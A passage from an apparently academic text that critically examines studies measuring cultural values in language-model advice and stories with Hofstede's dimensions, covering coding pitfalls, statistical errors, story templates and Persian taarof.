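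One request comes from a person in a family with weak immune systems. A medicine would help protect them all, but it makes this person violently ill. Kharchenko and colleagues count taking it as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. But Hofstede's definition of individualism also includes looking after immediate family. The request measures willingness to suffer for close relatives, and people in Sweden may be as willing to do that as people in Pakistan. The researchers acknowledge that they are not experts on the dimensions and that a student at an American university wrote the requests.

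They correlated the percentage of answers at one end of each dimension with the published country scores. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the five models.

| Dimension | Persona prompt in English | Request in the country's language |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.18 to 0.46 | −0.13 to 0.48 |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (masculinity) | 0.02 to 0.26 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
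| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.03 to 0.39 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
| Long-term orientation | −0.11 to 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
| Power distance | −0.49 to 0.14 | −0.40 to 0.02 |

The paper marks most of these correlations as statistically significant, including one of −0.03. A correlation that small would need thousands of independent observations to be significant, and there are only 36 countries. With 36, a correlation has to be above about 0.33 or below about −0.33 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. By that standard, 12 of the 50 correlations are significant, and four of those are negative. Individualism with persona prompts is the only combination in which all five models show a clear correlation in the expected direction, which fits the earlier results from advertising.

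For power distance, most models' answers correlated negatively with the countries' scores. If the percentages are shares of hierarchical answers, these models gave less hierarchical advice for more hierarchical countries. Kharchenko and colleagues imply this reading by treating a higher correlation as better performance. If the percentages are shares of egalitarian answers, the negative correlations mean that the models adapted their advice in the right direction. Long-term orientation was unlikely to show a correlation, because over 80 per cent of the answers favoured the long term regardless of the country.

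The researchers treat Japan as a case of stereotyping. When Command R+ was prompted to answer as an American, 72.4 per cent of its answers were individualist, compared with 19.6 per cent when it was prompted to answer as a Japanese person. Yet the individualism scores the researchers used were nearly equal, at 60 for the United States and 62 for Japan. The same answers would have counted as a success if judged against Hofstede's original scores or Morling and Lamoreaux's evidence from texts. The models may still have exaggerated the difference, but its direction is not clearly wrong.

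Other answers contained stereotypes that no score captures. When a user with a Russian persona asked whether to download social media, Command R+ advised giving up "weak American social media platforms" and drinking vodka with friends. Llama 3 called people "comrade" in most of its Russian answers and invented an Armenian proverb. A coder who records only which option the model recommended would give the vodka answer the same code as a sensible answer that also advised against downloading.

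### Labelling 281 debate statements

For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues wanted questions that nobody had written to fit a dimension. They collected 1,534 debates from Kialo, a website where users argue for and against a claim, and kept the 776 with at least three votes. They then had to decide which claims relate to Hofstede's dimensions.

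GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, from the United States, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, from China, labelled the statements. Each model judged every statement in English and in Chinese, which gave eight votes per statement. A statement counted as relevant to a dimension if it got at least four of the eight votes. This left 281 statements with 378 labels, because some statements received more than one. Individualism had 116 labels and long-term orientation had only 24.

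In the second step, the same models scored what agreeing with the statement would indicate, from −2 (strongly towards the low end of the dimension) to +2 (strongly towards the high end), with no zero. The median score became the label, and disagreeing received the opposite score. For example, "Organ donation should be mandatory" has a label of −2 for individualism, so a model that agrees gets −2 and a model that disagrees gets +2.

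Four people checked a sample of 81 labels on 56 statements and confirmed the models' judgement of relevance in 94.65 per cent of cases. Negru and colleagues considered kappa irrelevant because agreement was so high and the question had only two answers, but chance agreement is largest under those conditions. Two raters who each said yes to a random 95 per cent of statements would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. The raters saw only statements that the models had accepted, so the check could not show how many relevant statements the models had missed.

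The raters had more trouble with the scores. The table shows the difference between raters' scores, averaged over all pairs of raters, and the difference between the median human and median model scores.

| Dimension | Difference between two people | Difference between the human and model medians |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| Individualism | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (masculinity) | 1.18 | 0.59 |
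| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Indulgence | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Because the scale has no zero, two people who choose the same side can differ by at most 1 point. An average difference above 1 therefore means that some pairs put the same statement on opposite sides. The exact share of such pairs is unknown, but if people chose between "slight" and "strong" at random, pairs on the same side would differ by 0.5 points on average and pairs on opposite sides by 3. An average of 1.2 would then mean that 28 per cent of pairs chose opposite sides. Pairs who guessed every answer would differ by 1.75 points on average.

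Negru and colleagues view this disagreement as reflecting diverse and equally valid perspectives, and rely on the smaller differences between the medians. But medians can be close even when raters disagree. If four raters give −2, −1, 1 and 2, their median is 0, and a model median of 0.5 looks like a good match even though the raters split evenly over the direction. And if both readings are valid, the statement has no single score on that dimension. The study compares the United States with China, but its raters all came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations.

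Some of the labels are easy to dispute. "The Electoral College should be abolished" is labelled −1 for power distance, so agreeing with it counts as egalitarian. The Electoral College formally elects the American president and gives voters in small states more weight. Wanting every vote to count equally is egalitarian in one sense, but people also support or oppose the college because it helps or hurts their party, which has little to do with power distance. Someone who thinks employees should never contradict their boss can still agree with the statement because they want a national popular vote.

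Other statements have a similar problem. A model gets points for uncertainty avoidance if it favours the United Kingdom staying in the European Union over leaving without a close agreement, but its answer may simply reflect economic arguments. Support for legal marijuana counts as indulgence, but people can support it to keep others out of prison. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of long-term orientation. Its definitions list immediate gratification as the positive end, while its labels give +2 for supporting renewable energy. The labels are presumably right and the definition a slip, but anyone who used the definition to score new statements would reverse the results.

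### Whether models resemble the country that made them

After the four models had labelled the statements, Negru and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with each one. They conclude that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. Their main evidence is a chart in which the American and Chinese models differ in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

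For that chart, Negru and colleagues kept only the statements on which the two groups of models had answered differently, which greatly enlarges the gap. In an invented set of 100 statements about power distance, each is worth 1 point in one direction or the other. The groups give the same answer to 90 of them, with an average of −0.2. On the other ten, the American models take the egalitarian side seven times and the hierarchical side three times, and the Chinese models do the reverse. On the 0 to 100 scale that Negru and colleagues used, the American models score 40 and the Chinese models 60 on the ten disputed statements, but 44.5 and 46.5 on all 100.

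The selection also makes the two groups' scores mirror each other. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, their scores are equal and opposite, so any imbalance puts the groups equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. The chart can support a claim about the direction of a difference, but not its size or either group's position.

The paper also gives each model's average over all the relevant statements, so readers can redo the comparison without the selection. The table uses English for the American models and Chinese for the Chinese ones. The last two columns give the mean of each pair.

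| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 | American mean | Chinese mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.310 | −0.235 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.250 | 0.130 |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (masculinity) | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 | −0.455 | −0.275 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.300 | −0.295 |
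| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.635 | 0.865 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | −0.160 | −0.295 |

Both groups score about −0.30 on uncertainty avoidance. On the other five dimensions, they differ in the same direction as the published country scores, but only slightly. On the 0 to 100 scale, the groups are about 2 points apart on power distance, while the published scores for China and the United States are 80 and 40. The largest gap is on long-term orientation, but it disappears when all four models answer in English, with both groups averaging exactly 0.635.

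The two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama, differ from each other more than the American and Chinese groups differ on all six dimensions. The same is true of the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, on every dimension except individualism. On five of the six dimensions, the scores pair GPT-4.1 with Qwen and Llama with DeepSeek, so sorting the models into pairs by score would not group them by country.

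Qwen accounts for most of what remains. It differs from the American average in the expected direction on all six dimensions, while DeepSeek differs in the wrong direction on four (power distance, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance and indulgence). Negru and colleagues suggest that the two models may capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, one Confucian and one socialist. They also mention a simpler possibility, that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. The first explanation is hard to test because it would count both a hierarchical and an egalitarian model as typically Chinese. The data do support the narrower claim that Qwen 2.5 answered these statements in a somewhat more Chinese direction than the two American models did. Generalising about countries would require many more models from each.

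### Four decisions for a coder

Anyone who codes a model's advice must make the same decisions as these researchers, usually without a ready-made pair of options. Suppose Nisha, the young woman from Ahmedabad with a job offer in Mumbai, asks a chatbot whether to take it against her father's wishes. It replies: "Sit down with your father and ask what worries him. Your parents have done a great deal for you. But it is your life, and you should take the job."

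The coder must first choose a unit of text, such as the sentence or the whole reply. A reply with two collectivist sentences and one individualist recommendation is mostly collectivist when counted by sentence, but individualist when scored as a whole by what it recommends. Counting sentences also gives more weight to long replies, and a model may write longer replies for some countries than for others. If the difference between two countries reverses when the coder scores the same replies as wholes, the difference results from the choice of unit. For advice, the best unit is usually the final recommendation, with the reasons coded separately.

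The next step is to decide whether a statement is relevant to a dimension at all. The first sentence might concern power distance, or it might be advice any sensible friend would give. Coders who are looking for a dimension tend to find it, and they can end up counting a single remark about a father as evidence for power distance, collectivism and long-term orientation at once. Researchers can test for this by mixing in replies on unrelated topics, such as repairing a bicycle. If the coders find power distance in those too, their definition is too loose. The test set should also contain replies that the first coder or model rejected as irrelevant, since otherwise nobody will notice if some of them were relevant.

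Coders who agree that a passage about a daughter and her father concerns power distance may still disagree about its direction. One may think the daughter needs his permission, while another thinks she is negotiating with him as an equal. Opposite codes for the same passage are the clearest sign of a coding problem, but averaging hides them, so a report should state how often coders chose opposite ends of each dimension. If this happened often, the codebook needs a rule, because adding coders will not resolve the disagreement. For example, the rule could treat asking for a parent's reasons as neutral and asking for a parent's permission as high power distance.

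Finally, coders need one code for replies that take no side and a separate one for replies that have nothing to do with the dimension. Without a code for taking no side, they have to record balanced advice as a preference. The warning sign is a model that leans clearly in a forced choice but usually presents both sides when it answers freely. If 50 of 60 free replies are balanced, eight are individualist and two are collectivist, a coder who leaves out the balanced ones can report that the model is 80 per cent individualist. Counting all 60 gives 13 per cent individualist, 3 per cent collectivist and 83 per cent balanced.

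## Comparing stories written for different countries

Few stories end in a recommendation that a coder could score, so researchers have mostly compared stories with one another. They change only the nationality in the prompt and measure how much the texts differ. For example, they ask for a story about honesty for an Indian child, then for a Japanese child, a Brazilian child and so on. Any systematic difference between the stories therefore comes from the nationality.

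A model also writes different stories when it gets the same request twice, so the researcher needs several stories per nationality. If two stories for Japan differ as much as a story for Japan and a story for Brazil, the nationality had no measurable effect. "For an Indian kid" describes the reader and not the setting, so a story about a penguin would satisfy the request. These experiments therefore measure how models use a nationality when the request doesn't tell them how to use it.

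### Whether similar values go with similar wording

*Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) appears to be the first direct test of whether models write similar texts for countries with similar Hofstede scores. Six models wrote more than 370,000 stories on 35 topics, such as honesty, birds and the jungle, for 193 nationalities. The stories differed more between nationalities than within one, so the models responded to the nationality. The words that most distinguished GPT-3.5's stories for India included "Raj", "peacock" and "temple", while those for the United States included "Tommy" and "Mommy".

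To relate the stories to values, Bhatt and Diaz took each country in turn as a reference point and ranked the others twice. They first ranked them by how similar their stories were to the reference country's, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences developed for judging translations. They then ranked them by how close their values were to the reference country's, using the straight-line distance between the countries' six Hofstede scores. They compared the two rankings with a version of Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Masoud and colleagues also used.

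With Sweden as the reference country, for example, the order might be Norway, Germany, Pakistan by values and Norway, Pakistan, Germany by wording. One of the three pairs is then reversed, which gives a correlation of 0.33.

Averaged over all the reference countries, the correlations were close to zero. With Hofstede's scores, they were small and positive for every model's stories. With the World Values Survey, for which Bhatt and Diaz used 249 questions and 64 countries, most were small and negative. All were statistically significant, but with this much data even a negligible correlation can be significant. No known theory predicts that shared values make stories less alike, so both results are best read as showing that wording is barely related to values.

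The values in the stories may still vary with the country. One reason is that the distance weights Hofstede's six dimensions equally, so a third of the weight falls on uncertainty avoidance and masculinity, which have failed their largest recent tests. The more serious objection is that shared wording is a poor sign of shared values, as the end of Nisha's story illustrates. The table compares that ending with two invented alternatives by word edit distance, another measure that Bhatt and Diaz used. It counts the word replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other.

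| Sentence | Edits needed |
|---|---|
| Nisha nodded, tore the letter in half and went down to open the shop. | (original) |
| Nisha nodded, folded the letter in half and went down to catch the train. | 3 |
| Ingrid agreed, ripped up the offer and walked downstairs to unlock the bakery. | 11 |

The second sentence reverses the values of the first but uses most of the same words, while the third keeps the obedience in almost entirely different words. Any measure of word overlap would therefore rate the second sentence as similar to the first and the third as different.

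Word overlap can also suggest shared values where there are none. Countries with similar scores are often neighbours that have names and foods in common. Two stories about a boy called Mateo overlap a little whatever he does, so even the small positive correlation with Hofstede's scores may come from names.

Bhatt and Diaz chose these measures to capture differences such as "soccer" versus "football". In early experiments they tried measures of meaning, but the software replaced many culture-specific words with a symbol for "unknown" and found no difference between texts that clearly differed. They conclude that tests of a model's stated values are little guide to how it adapts its texts. Their own data cannot show this, because they never gave their models a questionnaire. It may well be true, though, and the gap that Huang and colleagues found between models' stated values and their choices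 also suggests it.

### Masking the cultural markers

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) removes cultural markers such as names and dishes and examines what remains, to distinguish two ways of adapting a story. In templated localization, the writer changes the cultural markers but keeps the plot and values the same. For example, Mark buys a sandwich after baseball practice and Biren buys a samosa after cricket practice, but both get too much change and go back to return it. In holistic localization, the plot and setting change too. In this version, Biren is a tired driver in Mumbai who finds a passenger's bag in his auto-rickshaw and turns round to return it.

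Users sometimes want templated localization, for instance when a teacher needs one story for several classes. It is a problem when a reader mistakes the result for a story from the culture it depicts.

Bhatt and colleagues used 125 topics, taking 35 from the earlier study and deriving the other 90 from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of people's basic moral concerns. For example, Hofstede's question about getting recognition for good performance became a story about "recognition". Such topics should give a model ample opportunity to vary the values in its stories. The researchers used Hofstede's work only to choose topics and did not compare the stories with country scores. Five models each wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, for a total of 120,625 stories per model.

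The first stage of the method looks for the words that give the nationality away:

1. For each nationality, score every word by how much more often it appears in that nationality's stories than one would expect by chance.
2. Mask the highest-scoring 1 per cent of the vocabulary, then 2 per cent, and so on.
3. At each step, have a classifier, a program trained to sort texts, guess which of the 193 nationalities each story was for.

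The researchers measured the classifier's success with an F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of each nationality's stories that it found. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.968 on GPT-4o mini's complete stories, but no better than random guessing (about 0.005) once the researchers had masked 11 per cent of the vocabulary. For the other models' stories, the score fell to that level when between 9 and 17 per cent was masked. Masking randomly chosen words lowered the score much more slowly.

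The 11 per cent is a share of the vocabulary, in which each word counts once however often it appears, so it does not mean that 11 per cent of each story is Indian or Japanese. The method also treats any word typical of a nationality as a marker. If stories for one country mention grandmothers and obedience more often than others do, the program may mask "grandmother" and "obeyed" along with the names, and so remove a difference in values before anyone has looked for it.

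The classifier had also been trained on complete stories, in which a name was usually enough to identify the country. Its failure on masked stories shows that it had relied on the masked words. A classifier trained on masked stories might have found other clues, and the next stage of the study suggests that the masked stories still contained some.

### How much the remaining texts have in common

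Stories that no longer reveal which country they were written for might still be quite different, so Bhatt and colleagues measured how similar they were. They reasoned that stories built on the same template would have gaps in the same places. For example, "A cat sat on the table" and "A dog sat on the floor" become the same sentence once the animals and places are masked.

One of their two measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of four-word sequences two stories share, divided by the number of distinct four-word sequences across both. The table gives the averages for pairs of GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic.

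| | Complete stories | Markers masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories for different nationalities | 0.0161 | 0.0206 | 0.0080 |
| Stories for the same nationality | 0.0217 | 0.0247 | 0.0224 |

Masking the markers made stories for different nationalities 28 per cent more similar in one model and between 26 and 67 per cent more similar in the other four. But the similarity was still very low. If two stories each contain 400 different four-word sequences, a rise from 0.0161 to 0.0206 means that they share about 16 sequences instead of 13. The case for a common template therefore depends on the relative rise, because about 98 per cent of the sequences still differ.

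The comparison with random masking makes the rise look more impressive than it is. A marker is by definition a word that seldom appears in other nationalities' stories, so masking it removes few matches. Random masking hides many words that two stories share, and hiding a shared word in only one story removes a match. This may explain why random masking halved the similarity between nationalities but hardly changed it within a nationality.

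Even after masking, stories for the same nationality were more alike than stories for different ones, so some trace of the nationality remained. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this but attribute most of the remaining similarity to a template that all nationalities share.

Some of the repeated sequences are stock phrases. For all 193 nationalities, at least one story began by giving a young boy's name and where he lived, an opening that human writers also use. Other sequences are more informative about the plot. In stories for 192 nationalities, the main character became a role model, which is a rather specific ending given that the stories' subjects included corruption and birds.

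The markers can also do harm. Bhatt and colleagues compared them with SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes that people from the relevant regions had rated for offensiveness. In GPT-4o mini's stories, 61 countries had markers that matched a stereotype, and for 19 of them, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the matches were offensive on average. One marker for Bangladesh was "beggar". However, at most 1.9 per cent of a country's markers matched, so some of these averages may depend on very few words. The method also does not measure whether a marker is accurate. It counts a khakhra hot from the pan as an Indian marker, even though this is the kind of mistake that Indian annotators caught.

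### The same plot in 236 countries

Two stories can have the same plot without sharing any four-word sequence, so someone has to read them to compare their plots. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. They set no topic and asked for a 1,500-word "potential" American, Norwegian or Angolan story. They included the word "potential" because the model otherwise often summarised existing novels or wrote in the country's language.

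The model repeatedly used the same plot, although it could have written about anything. Someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds the community in trouble, and solves the problem by reviving a tradition and organising an event. In the American version, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city, rescues her home town with a festival and stays. In a story for Ghana, the young people think only of their smartphones until a festival and lessons in traditional dance revive the village. In the Norwegian version, the heroine first meets a forest spirit. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories have the same title, "The Whispering Pines".

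Norwegians don't usually tell stories this way. Askeladden, the hero of the best-known Norwegian folk tales, leaves his family, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home. Rettberg and Wigers consider the American plot closer to those of Hallmark films, a line of American television romances. A newspaper analysis they cite found that the heroine returns to her home town in 40 per cent of 424 such films.

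The plot is fairly collectivist by Hofstede's definitions, since the heroine gives up her own career to serve her community. Yet models that answer questionnaires without a persona lean towards the values of rich Western countries, most of which score as individualist. An analyst who had seen only the questionnaire answers would probably not have expected this ending, especially in a story written for the United States.

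The evidence for a common plot is uneven. The 11,800 stories total almost 20 million words, and nobody read them all. Rettberg closely read the 200 Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled those of many other countries. After the first ten stories for a country, she found little that was new. Colleagues from several countries also read stories about places they knew. For the rest, the researchers relied on word counts and other computer analyses. They do not say what share of the stories follows the plot.

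A more abstract plot summary also fits more stories. In some Palestinian stories, soldiers attack villagers and the conflict never ends, which is very different from saving a town with a harvest festival, even if both stories include a festival. Some Indian stories begin with a character who wants to leave the village for an education, though many of these characters come back. If GPT-4o mini had written about Nisha, she might have taken the train to Mumbai, but there is a good chance she would have returned for the festival.

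Stories with the same plot can also differ in emphasis. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that children's stories about non-Western children stressed heritage, tradition and family far more than those about Western children. Nationality therefore changes more than the names, and templated localization is a matter of degree. Individualism scores would predict the direction of this difference for many of these countries, but stereotyping would also produce it.

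### Comparing meanings instead of words

Embeddings allow researchers to compare texts by meaning, even when the wording differs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) used embeddings to compare texts within one country. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short texts in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, the texts for each tradition were closer to authentic examples of it than to examples of the other two, so the models did distinguish between the traditions.

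The texts for different traditions also resembled each other, with embedding similarities between 0.52 and 0.66, where 1 means identical. Rathore takes this as a sign of partial homogenisation. But two texts of 150 to 200 words by the same model will have much in common anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the similarity comes from the way the model portrays the traditions.

Embeddings can miss values too. For *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026), four open models wrote about 13,000 stories from proverbs in 15 languages. Each model received a proverb in its original language and in translation, and the researchers compared the two stories. The overall meaning mostly stayed the same, but the researchers present examples in which power and initiative shifted to different characters. They warn that a measure of meaning can therefore overestimate how much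 of a culture a story preserves. Because they selected examples that kept the meaning but showed these shifts, the study does not establish how common the shifts are.

To study power distance in a story, a researcher mainly needs to know who makes the decisions. A story in which a father forbids his daughter to move away and one in which she persuades him to let her go could have very similar embeddings and teach the same lesson, that families should listen to each other.

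A more direct approach is to ask readers what a story teaches. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected story summaries from 14 combinations of language and culture and had people from the same backgrounds write down the moral of each. Models did the same, and the researchers compared the answers. This design allows for different readers drawing different lessons from the same story, which no comparison of texts can detect.

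### Changing the language instead of the nationality

All the nationality experiments used English, apart from some stories that GPT-4o mini wrote in other languages without being asked. In their 2025 study "Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI", Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang varied the language instead. They gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 the same psychological tests in English and Chinese, and collected 100 answers to each test in each language. Both models' answers gave more weight to relationships and context in Chinese than in English.

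In the test closest to ordinary writing, models recommended one of two advertising slogans for an insurance company, one about "your future" and the other about "your family's future". According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), the models were more likely to recommend the family slogan when the request was in Chinese. Telling a model in English to answer as an average person living in China had much the same effect.

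In Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026), Zhang and Lu describe the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards come from studies of people, whose answers vary far more than repeated answers from one model. Researchers usually measure the size of an effect relative to how much the answers vary, so a modest shift in a model's answers can look large.

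Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the results with eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and ERNIE 4.5. Their main experiments each used 30 to 60 questions, compared with 4 to 21 in the original tasks. The prompt language had no consistent effect. It affected a few models in particular tasks, but not in the same way across tasks.

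Sun and Wang's result seriously challenges any general claim about Chinese and English, but their study did not exactly repeat Lu and colleagues' work. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. They also made the models give reasons, which Khan and colleagues found can change a model's preferences considerably. In one experiment, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues report that this instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it may have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Sun and Wang did not test the slogans.

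The two studies show that language can shift value-laden answers in some models and tasks, but analysts should not assume that it will. Neither study included story writing. An analyst who compares stories for two countries should therefore use one language for both, or write every request in both languages. If the Indian stories are in Hindi and the American ones are in English, the analyst cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the language.

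The measure also has to work in every language being compared. Rathore found that requests in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced texts much less similar to the authentic examples than requests in English did. For the Rajasthani epic, the similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47. But the authentic examples were English translations, and the embedding program had learned mainly from English. If the models replied in the language of the request, their texts would have scored lower even if they were just as faithful.

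### Which models the findings describe

The models in these studies are mostly old or small.

| Study | Models that wrote the stories |
|---|---|
| Bhatt and Diaz | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemma (2B and 7B), Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 8B |
| Bhatt and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Rettberg and Wigers | GPT-4o mini |
| Alshaalan and colleagues | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen, Phi-3 |
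| Rathore | Claude Sonnet, Gemini |

No published comparison of stories by country appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. These models may rely less on templates, but the older results give no reason to assume so. The classifier failed on stories from Llama 3.3 70B after the researchers masked 9 per cent of the vocabulary, compared with 17 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The newest large study of stories, *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), is about gender. Sixteen models, including versions of GPT and Claude, wrote bedtime stories for children in families from 35 countries. The researchers compared stories for sons and daughters with the same model, country and storyteller. Across 62,711 stories, words about agency, such as ability and initiative, were 8.5 per cent more frequent for sons, and words about warmth and ties to others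 were 6.7 per cent less frequent.

The same method would work for countries. A researcher could keep the model, the storyteller and the child's gender the same, and compare how often such words appear in stories for Sweden and for Pakistan. This would measure something closer to individualism than counting shared phrases does, though warmth towards others is not the same as collectivism. The researcher would still need to check the counts against readers' judgements. When Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people read 50 pairs of stories, the word counts matched the readers' impressions better for some qualities than for others.

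## Finding the meanings that the dimensions leave out

Counting words about warmth or ambition can show that stories for two countries differ, but the same words may mean different things to readers in each country. Critics of the dimensions argue that words and actions get their meaning from conventions that members of a culture share. Hofstede's questionnaire does not ask about those conventions, so, the critics say, a country score cannot help an analyst decide what a line of dialogue means to those members. This argument mostly holds up, but researchers have measured such meanings, up to a point, for a Persian form of politeness.

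### Sounds, winks and sheep

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words "etic" and "emic" in the 1950s, from phonetics and phonemics. As Mostowlansky and Rota explain in *Emic and etic* (2020), phoneticians describe the sounds of all languages with one set of symbols, while phonemicists work out which differences matter to the speakers of one language. English speakers treat r and l as separate sounds, because "rip" and "lip" are different words. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in "great" quite differently, but English speakers hear the same word.

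Pike extended the distinction to all behaviour. An etic description uses categories the researcher chose in advance for every culture, such as Hofstede's dimensions. An emic description uses the distinctions that members of one culture make, often without noticing. For example, two members of parliament may make identical statements, one to get a bill passed and the other to use up the time for debating it. An observer who compared only their words would put both statements in the same category.

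In *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz used a similar example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. One boy's eyelid twitches, another winks at a friend, and a third makes fun of the wink by copying it. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement a thin description, and an account of what the boy is doing with it a thick description.

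Geertz argues that culture is public because meaning is public. A person can wink only if people already treat closing one eye as a signal. This strengthens the critics' argument, because a gesture's meaning is then more than one reader's private impression, and an analyst can check that reader's interpretation against other people's.

A story that Geertz heard in Morocco in 1968 shows how much can depend on interpretation. In 1912, robbers from a rebellious Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen was entitled to several times the value of the stolen goods, so he went with an allied sheikh and seized the tribe's sheep. The tribesmen came after them with rifles, but recognised the seizure as a claim for damages and agreed to pay 500 sheep. When Cohen brought the sheep home, French officers took him for a spy for the rebels, imprisoned him and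 confiscated the animals. The Berbers and the French both knew that Cohen had the sheep, but only the Berbers treated them as compensation.

Geertz did not think an anthropologist could write out a culture's conventions as rules that determine what people do. Cohen could have dropped his claim, and the tribe could have fought. Likewise, a character in a story can break a convention without making the story inaccurate. A reader who knows the convention will notice the breach and wonder what it means.

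### People who disagree in the same terms

Philippe d'Iribarne, a French researcher whose team has studied organisations in some fifty countries, is one of Hofstede's best-known critics. Hofstede looks for a national culture in people's average attitudes. But managers and workers in the same country often have opposite attitudes, and d'Iribarne thinks they share a frame of meaning in which they understand their disagreements. In *Theorising National Cultures* (2014), he looks for something that influences what people do without determining it.

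In an earlier article, *National Cultures and Organisations in Search of a Theory* (2009), d'Iribarne proposes that each society has a core concern, and that its members find many ways of coping with it. To do so, Americans largely refer to the contract, and the French to the *métier*, a person's trade or profession. Suppose an American and a French employee both refuse to work on Saturday. The American says the contract does not require it, while the French employee says nobody in that profession works on Saturdays. A questionnaire would record the same answer from both, although their reasons differ. If the American's boss replies that the contract does require it, the questionnaire would record opposite answers from the boss and the employee, although both appeal to the contract.

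D'Iribarne also questioned how Hofstede interprets stress at work, which raises a country's score for uncertainty avoidance. People might be tense because they dislike uncertainty or because they have no firm rules to rely on, so the same survey answer could have opposite causes in two countries.

One can accept these objections and keep the idea of national culture, which d'Iribarne defends against researchers who see only rival views within each society. His own frames are harder to test than country scores. Almost any American dispute at work can be described in terms of a contract, so it is unclear what evidence would count against that frame. Hofstede replied in 1999 that the two approaches complement each other, because he had supplied the skeleton and d'Iribarne the flesh. Someone analysing a story can also use d'Iribarne's approach to ask what the characters appeal to when they argue.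 For example, two heroines may both defy their fathers by taking a new job, but one claims a right to choose and the other says the job will help her family.

### A refusal that may mean yes

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often do not mean literally what they say. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) lists some of its forms. Hosts repeat an offer after a guest refuses it, and people decline gifts before accepting them and play down compliments. If a taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying.

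In one of their scenarios, a boss in an Iranian office offers an employee coffee, and the employee should decline at first. An invented continuation shows why this is difficult to analyse with the dimensions:

> Mr Karimi got up to pour himself some coffee and asked Sara whether she wanted a cup. She said no, he really mustn't trouble himself. He asked again, and she told him she was fine. He put a cup in front of her anyway. She thanked him and drank it.

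A reader who does not know taarof might see a boss who ignores what his employee says. An Iranian reader would more likely see two considerate people, one of whom wanted coffee from the start. The table shows what someone applying Hofstede's definitions might conclude about the passage.

| Dimension | Possible conclusion | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | High, because the boss overrules his employee, or low, because he serves her himself | Whether he overruled her at all |
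| Individualism | Low, because Sara cares more about sparing him trouble than about her own wishes | What her wishes were |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (masculinity) | Low, because she is modest | Whether she feels modest or is observing a form |
| Uncertainty avoidance | High, because both follow a fixed routine, or low, because neither needs a plain answer | How he knows when a refusal is final |

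The coder has to decide whether Sara's refusal was sincere or ritual before choosing a code. The main evidence for high power distance is that the boss overruled her, which is true only if she was sincere. The wording is the same either way, and the definition of power distance does not help the coder decide.

Country scores do not help either. In another of Sadr and colleagues' scenarios, an employee in Iran brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive. This time the chief executive should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful. Iran's scores are the same in both scenes, so a writer could not tell from the scores alone when a character should refuse.

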